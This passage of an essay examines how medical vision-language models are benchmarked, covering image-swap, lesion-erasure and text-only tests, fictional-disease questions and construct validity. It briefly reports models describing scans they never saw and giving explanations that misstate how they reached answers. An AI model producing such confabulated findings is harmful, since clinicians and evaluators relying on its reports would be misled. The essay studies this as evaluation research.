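In a variant of this test, Gu and colleagues replaced one distractor with "Unknown". GPT-5's score without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and they infer that models treat "Unknown" as a weak distractor instead of a way to abstain. The size of the rise supports this, since a model that knows 22% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 38% with five options and about 42% with four. But the original diagnosis still counted as the correct answer, so a model that sensibly chose "Unknown" was marked wrong. This may be why o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

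### Swapping in an image of another disease

For the fifth test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended on specific visual features. They replaced the original image with a picture of a distractor disease, which they found through Google Images and checked by hand. This made that distractor the correct answer. Each question in their published examples has three substitute images, and the percentages they report are consistent with 120 answers in total.

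| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

They conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of pictures and answers rather than interpreting the images. But the figures are more favourable to the models. GPT-5 gave the original answer 83.3% of the time before the swap. If it had ignored the image, it would have kept giving those answers, which were now wrong, and scored at most 16.7%. It scored 51.7%, so the new image must have changed its answer to the correct one at least 35% of the time.

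Some of the drop probably came from harder images, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. They had chosen the original questions because the images gave strong clues to the diagnosis, and the diseases among the distractors may not be as easy to recognise. One original image showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain sits too low in the skull. When it was replaced with an image of Paget disease of bone, all five models recognised the disease. When it was replaced with an image of a cerebral aneurysm, all five answered "Paget disease". The models had clearly responded to the new image, and their shared mistake suggests that it was misleading.

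In the dermatomyositis question, by contrast, four of the five models still answered "dermatomyositis" when the image showed porphyria. They may have ignored the image or confused two diseases that affect the skin. Accuracy counts all these errors alike, although a model that misreads the new image has a different weakness from one that ignores it. If doctors had also answered the swapped questions, their scores would have shown how much harder the new images were.

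The sample is also small. If a model's three answers to a question tend to be right or wrong together, the 95% interval for GPT-5's 51.7% runs from about 37% to 66%. A drop of 32 points is still too large to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

Gu and colleagues combine the five tests into a robustness score. Swapping the images lowers the score only if accuracy falls, so GPT-4o counts as perfectly robust on this test, although it was wrong more than half the time with both the original and the swapped images.

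Other researchers use software to choose the substitute images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) replaces the original image with one that the software rates as similar but that has a different correct answer. A model then can't succeed just by recognising the body part. But the most similar images are also the most likely to show diseases that nobody could tell apart, so a radiologist should check them.

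### Swapping chest radiographs

Swapping images is easier with yes-or-no questions, because the tester needs only a radiograph with the finding and one without it. In June 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. A model that received only the text scored 55.3%, beating two of the five multimodal models. Answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%, so this result is better evidence that the two models did poorly than that the text gave away the answers.

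Scores on the 1,976 questions that needed the radiograph are balanced accuracies, the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The text-only model scored 53.0%. MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 57.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 61.0% and Gemma-4-26B 63.4%, so the radiographs helped these three models, though not by much.

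Lotfinia and colleagues then swapped the radiographs. Their main measure, the opposite-label flip rate (OFR), is the share of a model's initially correct answers that change when the radiograph is replaced with another patient's that has the opposite label. If the original shows fluid around the lung, for example, the replacement shows none. Because any new image might change an answer, they also swapped in another patient's radiograph with the same label, which should leave the answer unchanged.

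| System | Answers changed, opposite label (OFR) | Answers changed, same label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 31 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 30 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 23 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1 point |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| RAD-DINO (classifier that sees only the image) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 42 points |

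LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often under both swaps, so the changes did not depend on the finding. The first three models responded to the finding, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed.

RAD-DINO, which uses only the image, also kept 40% of its answers, so these results do not show that the other models ignore the image half the time. A system can keep an answer because it misreads the new radiograph or because the labelling software mislabelled it. A fair target for these models is therefore closer to RAD-DINO's 59.5% than to 100%.

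The replacement radiographs also differed from the originals in ways other than the finding. For example, if patients with fluid around the lung often have a drain in place, a model could base its answer on the drain rather than the fluid. *ModaLens* reduces this problem by taking nearly all its replacement images from another examination of the same patient.

Random swaps are harder to interpret because the correct answer may or may not change. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, gave seven models yes-or-no questions with an unrelated medical image. The models kept 61.9% of their original answers. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the image is not always necessary, but about half the answers would match by chance, given how often the models answered "yes" under each condition. More worryingly, the models' average confidence was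 90% with the wrong image and 87% with the right one.

### Hiding or erasing the abnormality

A swap replaces the whole image, so it can't show which part the model used. To test that, Lotfinia and colleagues placed a black rectangle over the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence for the finding. The three multimodal models that had responded to the swaps changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. RAD-DINO changed only 6.3%, though it depends entirely on the image. Two radiologists who read a sample of the covered images changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. Signs of the finding often extend beyond the rectangle, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a reader ignored the finding.

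In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead used software to fill in the abnormality with surrounding tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the abnormality intact. They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on X-rays, other scans and pictures from inside the bowel. The models were right on 83–89% of the images that still contained the abnormality. After it was erased, they still reported it in 41–62% of 219 images.

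When the image was replaced with a blank grey one, none of the nine models' answers mentioned the abnormality, and all of them included a request for a better image. A tester who had only removed the images would have concluded that these models depend on them completely.

Specialists who did not know which images had been edited checked 36 edited images and still saw the abnormality in 16. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the models still reported the abnormality 43.3% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%), though 20 images are few and only one specialist judged each. Some questions were only about "an abnormality", so "yes" could be correct if the image contained another one. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it in 38–54% of erased images.

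Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, which then reported only 9.6% of the erased abnormalities. On 103 pairs of unedited bowel images, each pair from the same patient, the model did no better than before the training, so a good result on edited images may not carry over to unedited ones.

### Keeping the image and changing the text

The reverse test leaves the image unchanged and adds misleading text. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) used 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. A fictional colleague's suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy from 100% to 27%, and an invented vignette that pointed to the wrong disease reduced it to 6.8%.

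The model is old, and the test is fair only when the image is enough to establish the diagnosis. If a radiograph fits both sarcoidosis and tuberculosis, a doctor should also shift towards tuberculosis when the history suggests it. If the image fits only one disease, however, a model that follows the vignette gives the text too much weight.

### A procedure for a benchmark builder

The cheapest tests come first, because their results help the builder to choose questions for the more expensive ones.

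1. Ask every question at least three times with its image, shuffling the options each time. This measures how often answers change for no medical reason.
2. Remove the images, once silently and once with a notice and a request to guess. Count refusals separately and correct the scores for guessing.
3. Choose about 100 questions and find two new images for each, of the same type of scan. One should come from another patient with the same diagnosis, and the other from a patient with one of the distractor diseases. Drop any question whose vignette rules out the new disease.
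4. Have two radiologists answer the swapped questions without seeing the answer key. Keep the questions on which both choose the intended diagnosis for each new image.
5. Give the remaining questions to the model. Count how often it moves to the new diagnosis, keeps the old one or chooses something else.

Suppose 60 questions remain, and the model answered all of them correctly with the original images. If it switches to the new diagnosis on 45 of them when the new image shows a different disease, and keeps the old diagnosis on 52 when the new image shows the same disease, it is using the images to tell the diseases apart. The 95% interval for 45 out of 60 is 63% to 84%, so a set this small can give a clear result. If the model keeps the old diagnosis on 45 questions when the disease has changed, it is probably answering from the text. If it mostly chooses a third disease, the image affects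 its answer, but the model can't read the image well enough to identify the disease.

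## Telling diagnostic reasoning from pattern matching

Swapping the images can show that a model uses them, but not how it gets from an image to a diagnosis. A model can reach a correct answer in at least five ways, and only some of them would help it diagnose a new patient.

### Five routes to a correct answer

| Route | How it could produce "sarcoidosis" for the 34-year-old | A test that helps to isolate it |
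|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | The model detects enlarged nodes at both lung roots | Swap in a scan with different findings |
| Inferring the disease from findings | It weighs the nodes and the clear lungs against each candidate disease | Supply findings written by a radiologist who doesn't know the diagnosis |
| Recalling that certain words go with a disease | It links "painful red nodules on the shins" with sarcoidosis | Remove the image, then delete or reword the phrase |
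| Recalling the case | It saw this case and its answer in training | Use comparable cases that nobody has published |
| Exploiting the format | It picks the longest option, or the one most like the others | Show only the options, or ask an open question |

The first two routes make up most of a radiologist's diagnostic work. A model may also combine routes. For example, it might recognise only that the image is a chest radiograph, rule out two options on that basis and choose the best-known disease among the rest. The tests therefore estimate how much a set of questions depends on each route, but they rarely show how a model answered a particular question.

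Inference is especially hard to separate from word association, because a doctor who connects shin nodules with sarcoidosis is also recalling an association. One way to test for the difference is to change the vignette so that the diagnosis should change too. For example, the new version could keep the nodules but add that the patient's sputum grew the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. Tuberculosis can cause the same nodules, so a model that weighs the evidence should switch to it, while a model that mainly links the nodules with sarcoidosis may still answer sarcoidosis.

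A patient's history can also contradict the scan. Sharma and colleagues included one such case in ClinEdge and passed only the systems that based their reports on the images rather than the history. Trusting a misleading history over the image is one of the 18 recurring failures they list.

### Recognising a disease at sight

Pattern matching is a normal part of how radiologists diagnose. The cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* are "spot diagnoses", and qualified radiologists named most of them from a single image. A radiologist may recognise a characteristic image at once and work out the reasons afterwards. A model that recognises sarcoidosis from the shape of the shadows at the lung roots is using the same skill, which would also work on other patients with those shadows. Cues in the wording of a vignette or a list of options belong to the quiz and may have no counterpart in a clinic.

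Models can recognise a fair amount in images without a clinical history. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy*, removed the contextual information from 208 image questions used in a medical school's examinations. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 75.5% correctly. However, only about a third of the questions were on radiology, some came with answer options, and a student examination is presumably easier than RadLE.

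Image patterns can also mislead a model into describing the anatomy it expects instead of the anatomy in the picture. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tests for this with images of rare anatomical variants. In one task, the researchers asked whether each image showed anything atypical, using the same wording every time, so the question could not reveal which images were atypical. They required a justification for each "yes", and GPT-5 judged whether it described the actual variant, which exposes lucky guesses. Builders of diagnosis questions could also keep the wording identical and check justifications.

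### What an explanation can prove

Reading a model's explanation is an imperfect check on how it reached its answer. The model generates both as text that fits what came before, so the explanation may not match the calculation that led to the answer. The models in the Mirage study described scans they had never received, so a convincing account of the findings doesn't prove that a model saw the scan. Some explanations also come after the decision, as in some of the examples published by Gu and colleagues, who had GPT-5 choose an option before they asked for its reasons.

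A Japanese study shows that the quality of a model's explanation may reveal little about its use of the image. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, gave eight models 233 image questions from Japan's radiology board examination. Two radiologists then rated four of the models' responses to the 92 questions from 2024, without knowing which model had written each response. Their five-point scale covered both image interpretation and explanation.

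| Model | Median ratings from the two radiologists | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4 and 4.5 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 and 5 | 70% | 59% |

The images clearly helped Gemini, but o3's five-point gain could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Readers could hardly have guessed from the explanations that o3 would do almost as well without the images. However, o3 correctly described minimal contrast enhancement and a small calcification in one brain tumour, so its findings were not all invented. One rater had helped set the answer key for the 2024 questions and may have rated explanations higher when they ended in the right answer.

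An incorrect explanation is more informative than a correct one. If a model reports cysts in kidneys that look normal, a radiologist can find the error by checking the scan, without knowing how the model produced the explanation. Audits of explanations are therefore better at finding faults than at confirming good reasoning.

Gu and colleagues looked for such faults in their sixth stress test. They asked models to think step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. They then read the models' explanations on several benchmarks and found three recurring problems. Some correct answers rested on findings that were not in the image. Some explanations started from a misreading and made it worse. Others described parts of the image in an orderly way but did not help reach the answer. The paper gives examples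 of these problems without counts, so it does not show how common they are.

Experts can also rate accuracy separately from the other qualities of an answer. When Sharma and colleagues did this for open answers, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had the lowest average accuracy rating of seven systems (2.05 out of 5), but its clinical relevance rating (2.60) was in the middle of the group. They describe its answers as "fluent clinical prose built on misread films".

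### RadLE's list of visual reasoning errors

The RadLE team worked with radiologists and cognitive psychologists to classify the mistakes in models' written reasoning. The table gives the six main types, with examples from GPT-5.

| Category | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Missing a visible abnormality | Overlooked a ureter that had ballooned into the bladder |
| Perceptual | Reporting something that isn't there | Described cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
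| Perceptual | Putting a finding in the wrong place | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but not that it was inside the heart |
| Interpretive | Misinterpreting a finding | Saw a raised collarbone, a sign of a separated joint above the shoulder, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Interpretive | Stopping too early | Settled on a disease of the brainstem from one region, and missed Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation |
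| Communication | Contradicting its own findings | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the radiograph normal |

The distinction matters for fixing a model, because one that misses the ureter needs better image reading, while one that detects the raised collarbone but names the wrong joint needs better inference. With the over-inflated lungs, the model apparently made the right observation but failed to use it.

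The list also includes four "cognitive biases", which can contribute to any of these errors. For example, GPT-5 returned to its first diagnosis of a child's hip after noting signs of the correct one, and in another case it focused on an artefact in the spleen and missed a shrunken liver. It also tended to diagnose rare malformations of the lung's blood vessels as pneumonia or a clot. The team calls this availability bias and suggests that common diseases dominate the training data. But a reader who could not make out the malformation might sensibly guess a common disease, so poor image reading would produce the same answers. The team presents the biases as observed tendencies and does not claim to know what causes them.

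RadLE does not report how many errors of each type there were. It refers to the "prevalence of perceptual errors", but the examples alone cannot show which type is most common.

### Checking explanations step by step

Yao and colleagues did count errors in the expert review of MedThinkVQA explanations mentioned earlier. GPT-5 mini had split the explanations from 50 cases into 202 single steps. Of the 44 wrong steps, 34 (77%) involved misreading an image, and the other 10 involved faulty reasoning. The two experts' labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82.

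GPT-5 labelled a larger sample and could assign more than one type of error to each step. Of 1,509 wrong steps, 64% involved misreading an image, 39% faulty reasoning, 24% a gap in medical knowledge and 13% a misunderstanding of the history. In the 182 wrong steps that GPT-5 considered critical to the diagnosis, image errors rose to 69% and knowledge errors to 33%. Its agreement with the two experts had kappas of 0.70 and 0.84. Misread images were the most common problem in both sets of labels, but reasoning errors were more frequent in GPT-5's labels than in the experts'.

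The 77% is easy to misinterpret because it also depends on how many steps of each kind the explanations contained. Suppose 150 of the 202 steps described images and 52 drew conclusions. The error rates would then be nearly equal, at 34/150 (23%) for image reading and 10/52 (19%) for reasoning. Steps from the same case are also related, since one misread scan can cause errors in several of them. A more useful report would give the error rate for each kind of step and identify the first error in each case.

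Misread images may also explain why longer reasoning has mixed effects. On MedThinkVQA, where a case has about eight images, longer reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by up to 8.1 points, and the gain was largest when the model had most of the images. On RadLE, with one image and no history, it hardly helped GPT-5. A model can use reasoning to combine several findings, but not to recover one it missed in the image. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did worse when it reasoned before answering, because it mostly repeated its misreadings.

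### Taking away the correct option

Text-only experiments can examine recall and inference without also testing image reading. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the original answer should choose the new option, while one that relied on a familiar pairing of question and answer might choose a wrong one.

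A clinician checked the 100 altered questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was right in 68. In the other 32, removing the official answer presumably left an option that was defensible, or at least not clearly wrong, even though the examination has only one official answer per question.

All six models lost accuracy on the 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79% and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length, lost the least.

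Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. However, the altered version is harder, because a reader must be confident that every other option is wrong to choose "None of the other answers", rather than just find one option more likely than the rest. Test-takers also learn to pick the best option available. In the rheumatology study described earlier, most models never chose "none of the above" even when it was right. Doctors might lose marks on the altered questions too, but none took the test. A useful control would add the same option to questions where it is wrong, to measure how readily each model picks it.

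The method works for imaging only when the scan rules out every distractor. If "None of the other answers" replaced sarcoidosis in the question about the 34-year-old, lymphoma would still fit the radiograph, and a careful reader could choose it. The method would be fair if the correct answer were a wrist fracture and the distractors were four other bone injuries plainly absent from the scan.

### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

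Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested models on fictional medicine. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, with its own anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from it, for a total of 488. The tested models never saw the textbooks, so they could not have learned the answers.

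They still averaged 64%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions and said they had mostly guessed.

A further test with DeepSeek-V3 gives some idea of how this was possible. It scored 70% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the answer options. The options alone therefore raised its score about 21 points above guessing, and the question text added about 24 more. The options it chose were not significantly longer than the rest, so picking the longest option does not explain the result. Its written reasoning sometimes included the observation that highly specific answers tend to be right in examinations, and sometimes the assumption that the invented diseases resembled real ones.

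That last habit is partly reasonable, because a doctor who met an unfamiliar autoimmune disease would also reason from known ones. Some of the 64% could therefore reflect sensible inference. But language models wrote both the right and the wrong options, and other language models may recognise which option such a writer would treat as correct. The result is therefore more worrying for benchmarks with machine-written questions, such as ReXVQA, than for those that take their test options from experts, such as MedThinkVQA.

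Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions (R² = 0.60), which Griot and colleagues take as a sign that better pattern recognition accounts for part of the progress on medical benchmarks. But stronger models are better at many things, so this correlation cannot show how much of a MedQA score comes from test-taking skill.

Neither experiment included an image, so neither measured how well models read scans. They show that a model can gain a lot from the text of a question without knowing the medicine. A similar experiment with images could use real scans and invented disease names. The tester would define each disease by how it looks on a scan, for example "disease A enlarges the nodes at both lung roots" and "disease B leaves a cavity near the top of one lung", and ask which disease the patient has. The model could not recall what usually goes with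 either name, so it would have to match the image to a definition. This would test image reading and simple inference, but not knowledge of real diseases.

### Construct validity

All of these experiments examine whether a test measures what its builder says it measures, which psychologists call construct validity. They need the concept because nobody can measure intelligence or depression directly, as one measures height, and the same is true of "diagnostic reasoning". Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues apply it to medical AI in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), emphasising two kinds of evidence. Content validity concerns whether the questions represent the work being tested, and criterion validity concerns whether the score predicts an outcome outside the test.

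Alaa and colleagues tried to measure criterion validity for MedQA. They matched each question to ten notes from a hospital in which doctors had dealt with the same diagnosis or drug, then tested seven models on both. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital records | Records matched to questions it got right | Records matched to questions it got wrong |
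|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

They conclude that a correct MedQA answer does little to predict a model's accuracy on the matching patients, because accuracy on those patients was only slightly higher than on all patients. That comparison understates the link, since the figure for all patients includes the matched ones. The last two columns give a better comparison. For four of the seven models, accuracy was 27 to 36 points higher on patients whose matching question the model had answered correctly, but for GPT-4 the difference was only 3 points.

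However, the models ranked differently on MedQA and the records. Llama 3 was second to last on MedQA and first on the records. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06. GPT-4 often gave no answer for the records, but excluding it raises the correlation only to about 0.2. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation well, all of them are now old, and only the MedQA questions had answer options. The result is still a reason not to choose a model for a hospital by its rank on quiz questions.

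A similar study of scans could match each quiz case to ten hospital patients with the same disease. It would cover only part of the problem, because it would include no healthy people.

### "It answers quiz cases"

This is the weakest claim a benchmark score could support, and the easiest to establish. It needs a sound answer key, enough cases and some assurance that the model has not seen them. The claim should also state the question format, because Sharma and colleagues found that the verdict on a system changed in 16 of 42 comparisons when they asked about the same patient in a different format.

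This dependence remains even when the questions come from real patients. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) describes 1,245 questions from orthopaedic and sports medicine cases at a Beijing hospital. The best models scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions but barely 60% on open questions that combined images and text. A paper could truthfully report either score as performance on "real patient cases".

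### "It reads scans"

A claim of diagnostic reasoning requires questions that can't be answered without the scan, and a score that falls or changes when the scan is changed. The image-swap results support a limited version of this claim, since several models changed their answers to fit the new image, though not reliably. A stronger version would also require testing on whole scans instead of key images, and on normal scans as well as abnormal ones.

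The questions must also require the right kind of reading. Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians rate benchmarks from 1 to 3 on ten scales. Five scales covered reasoning, such as the number of steps and the handling of uncertainty, and five the images, such as the detail required and whether the text alone was enough to answer the question. The clinicians agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.90.

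| Benchmark | What the clinicians thought it demands | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | Little reasoning and little from the image | 87.4% |
| JAMA | Much reasoning, mostly possible from the text | 86.6% |
| NEJM | Much reasoning and close image reading | 80.9% |
| VQA-RAD | Little reasoning, but the image is necessary | 67.9% |
| PMC-VQA | Little reasoning, but the image is necessary | 58.9% |

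GPT-5 scores lowest on the two sets that depend on the image and need little inference. This is consistent with image reading being its main weakness, although the sets also differ in format and in the quality of their answer keys. An average across all five sets would hide this pattern.

These ratings help in planning a benchmark, but they can't replace the text-only control because they describe what a clinician would need to answer the questions.

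### "It diagnoses patients"

Testing this claim requires patients who were not chosen for their teaching value. A convincing study would enrol everyone who had a certain scan at a hospital over some period, including people with nothing wrong and people whose diagnosis remained uncertain. The model would get the same information the radiologist had at the time, and the researchers would follow all the patients and count both missed and false diagnoses. To show that the model also improves care, they would need a randomised trial.

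Among the imaging benchmarks, *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* probably has the closest design. It tested ten models on 360 public teaching cases and 360 routine hospital cases, using the same marking scheme. But the teaching cases contain more rare diseases, and the two sets come from different sources and are in different languages. Any of these differences could explain a gap between a model's two scores. The hospital cases are also spread evenly over nine subspecialties, unlike a real hospital's workload.

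Comparing the models' rankings on the two halves would avoid some of these problems, but ten models are too few for a precise estimate. If their scores on teaching cases and hospital cases had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the quiz could predict hospital performance very well or not at all.

Models have done poorly on other hospital cases, though none of those cases came from unselected patients. In the earlier study of 301 surgical patients, models that read the radiologists' reports did little better on lung and breast lesions than someone would by always naming the most common disease. In ClinEdge, which bases its answer key on real outcomes, the seven systems passed only 21% of 224 attempts, and 11 of the 32 cases had no passing attempt. Sharma and colleagues chose those cases because they expected pattern matching to fail on them, so the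 21% pass rate is not an estimate for ordinary patients.

Diagnosis also involves steps that are already complete when a quiz question begins. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues scored models on several stages of a case, including the differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. According to Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did poorly at the earlier stages. Some of the gap may come from how the answers were marked, since a list of possible diseases can be wrong in more ways than a single answer. But a case-based question usually starts after a doctor has ordered the right scan, and the question about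 the 34-year-old would not test whether the model knew to ask for a biopsy.
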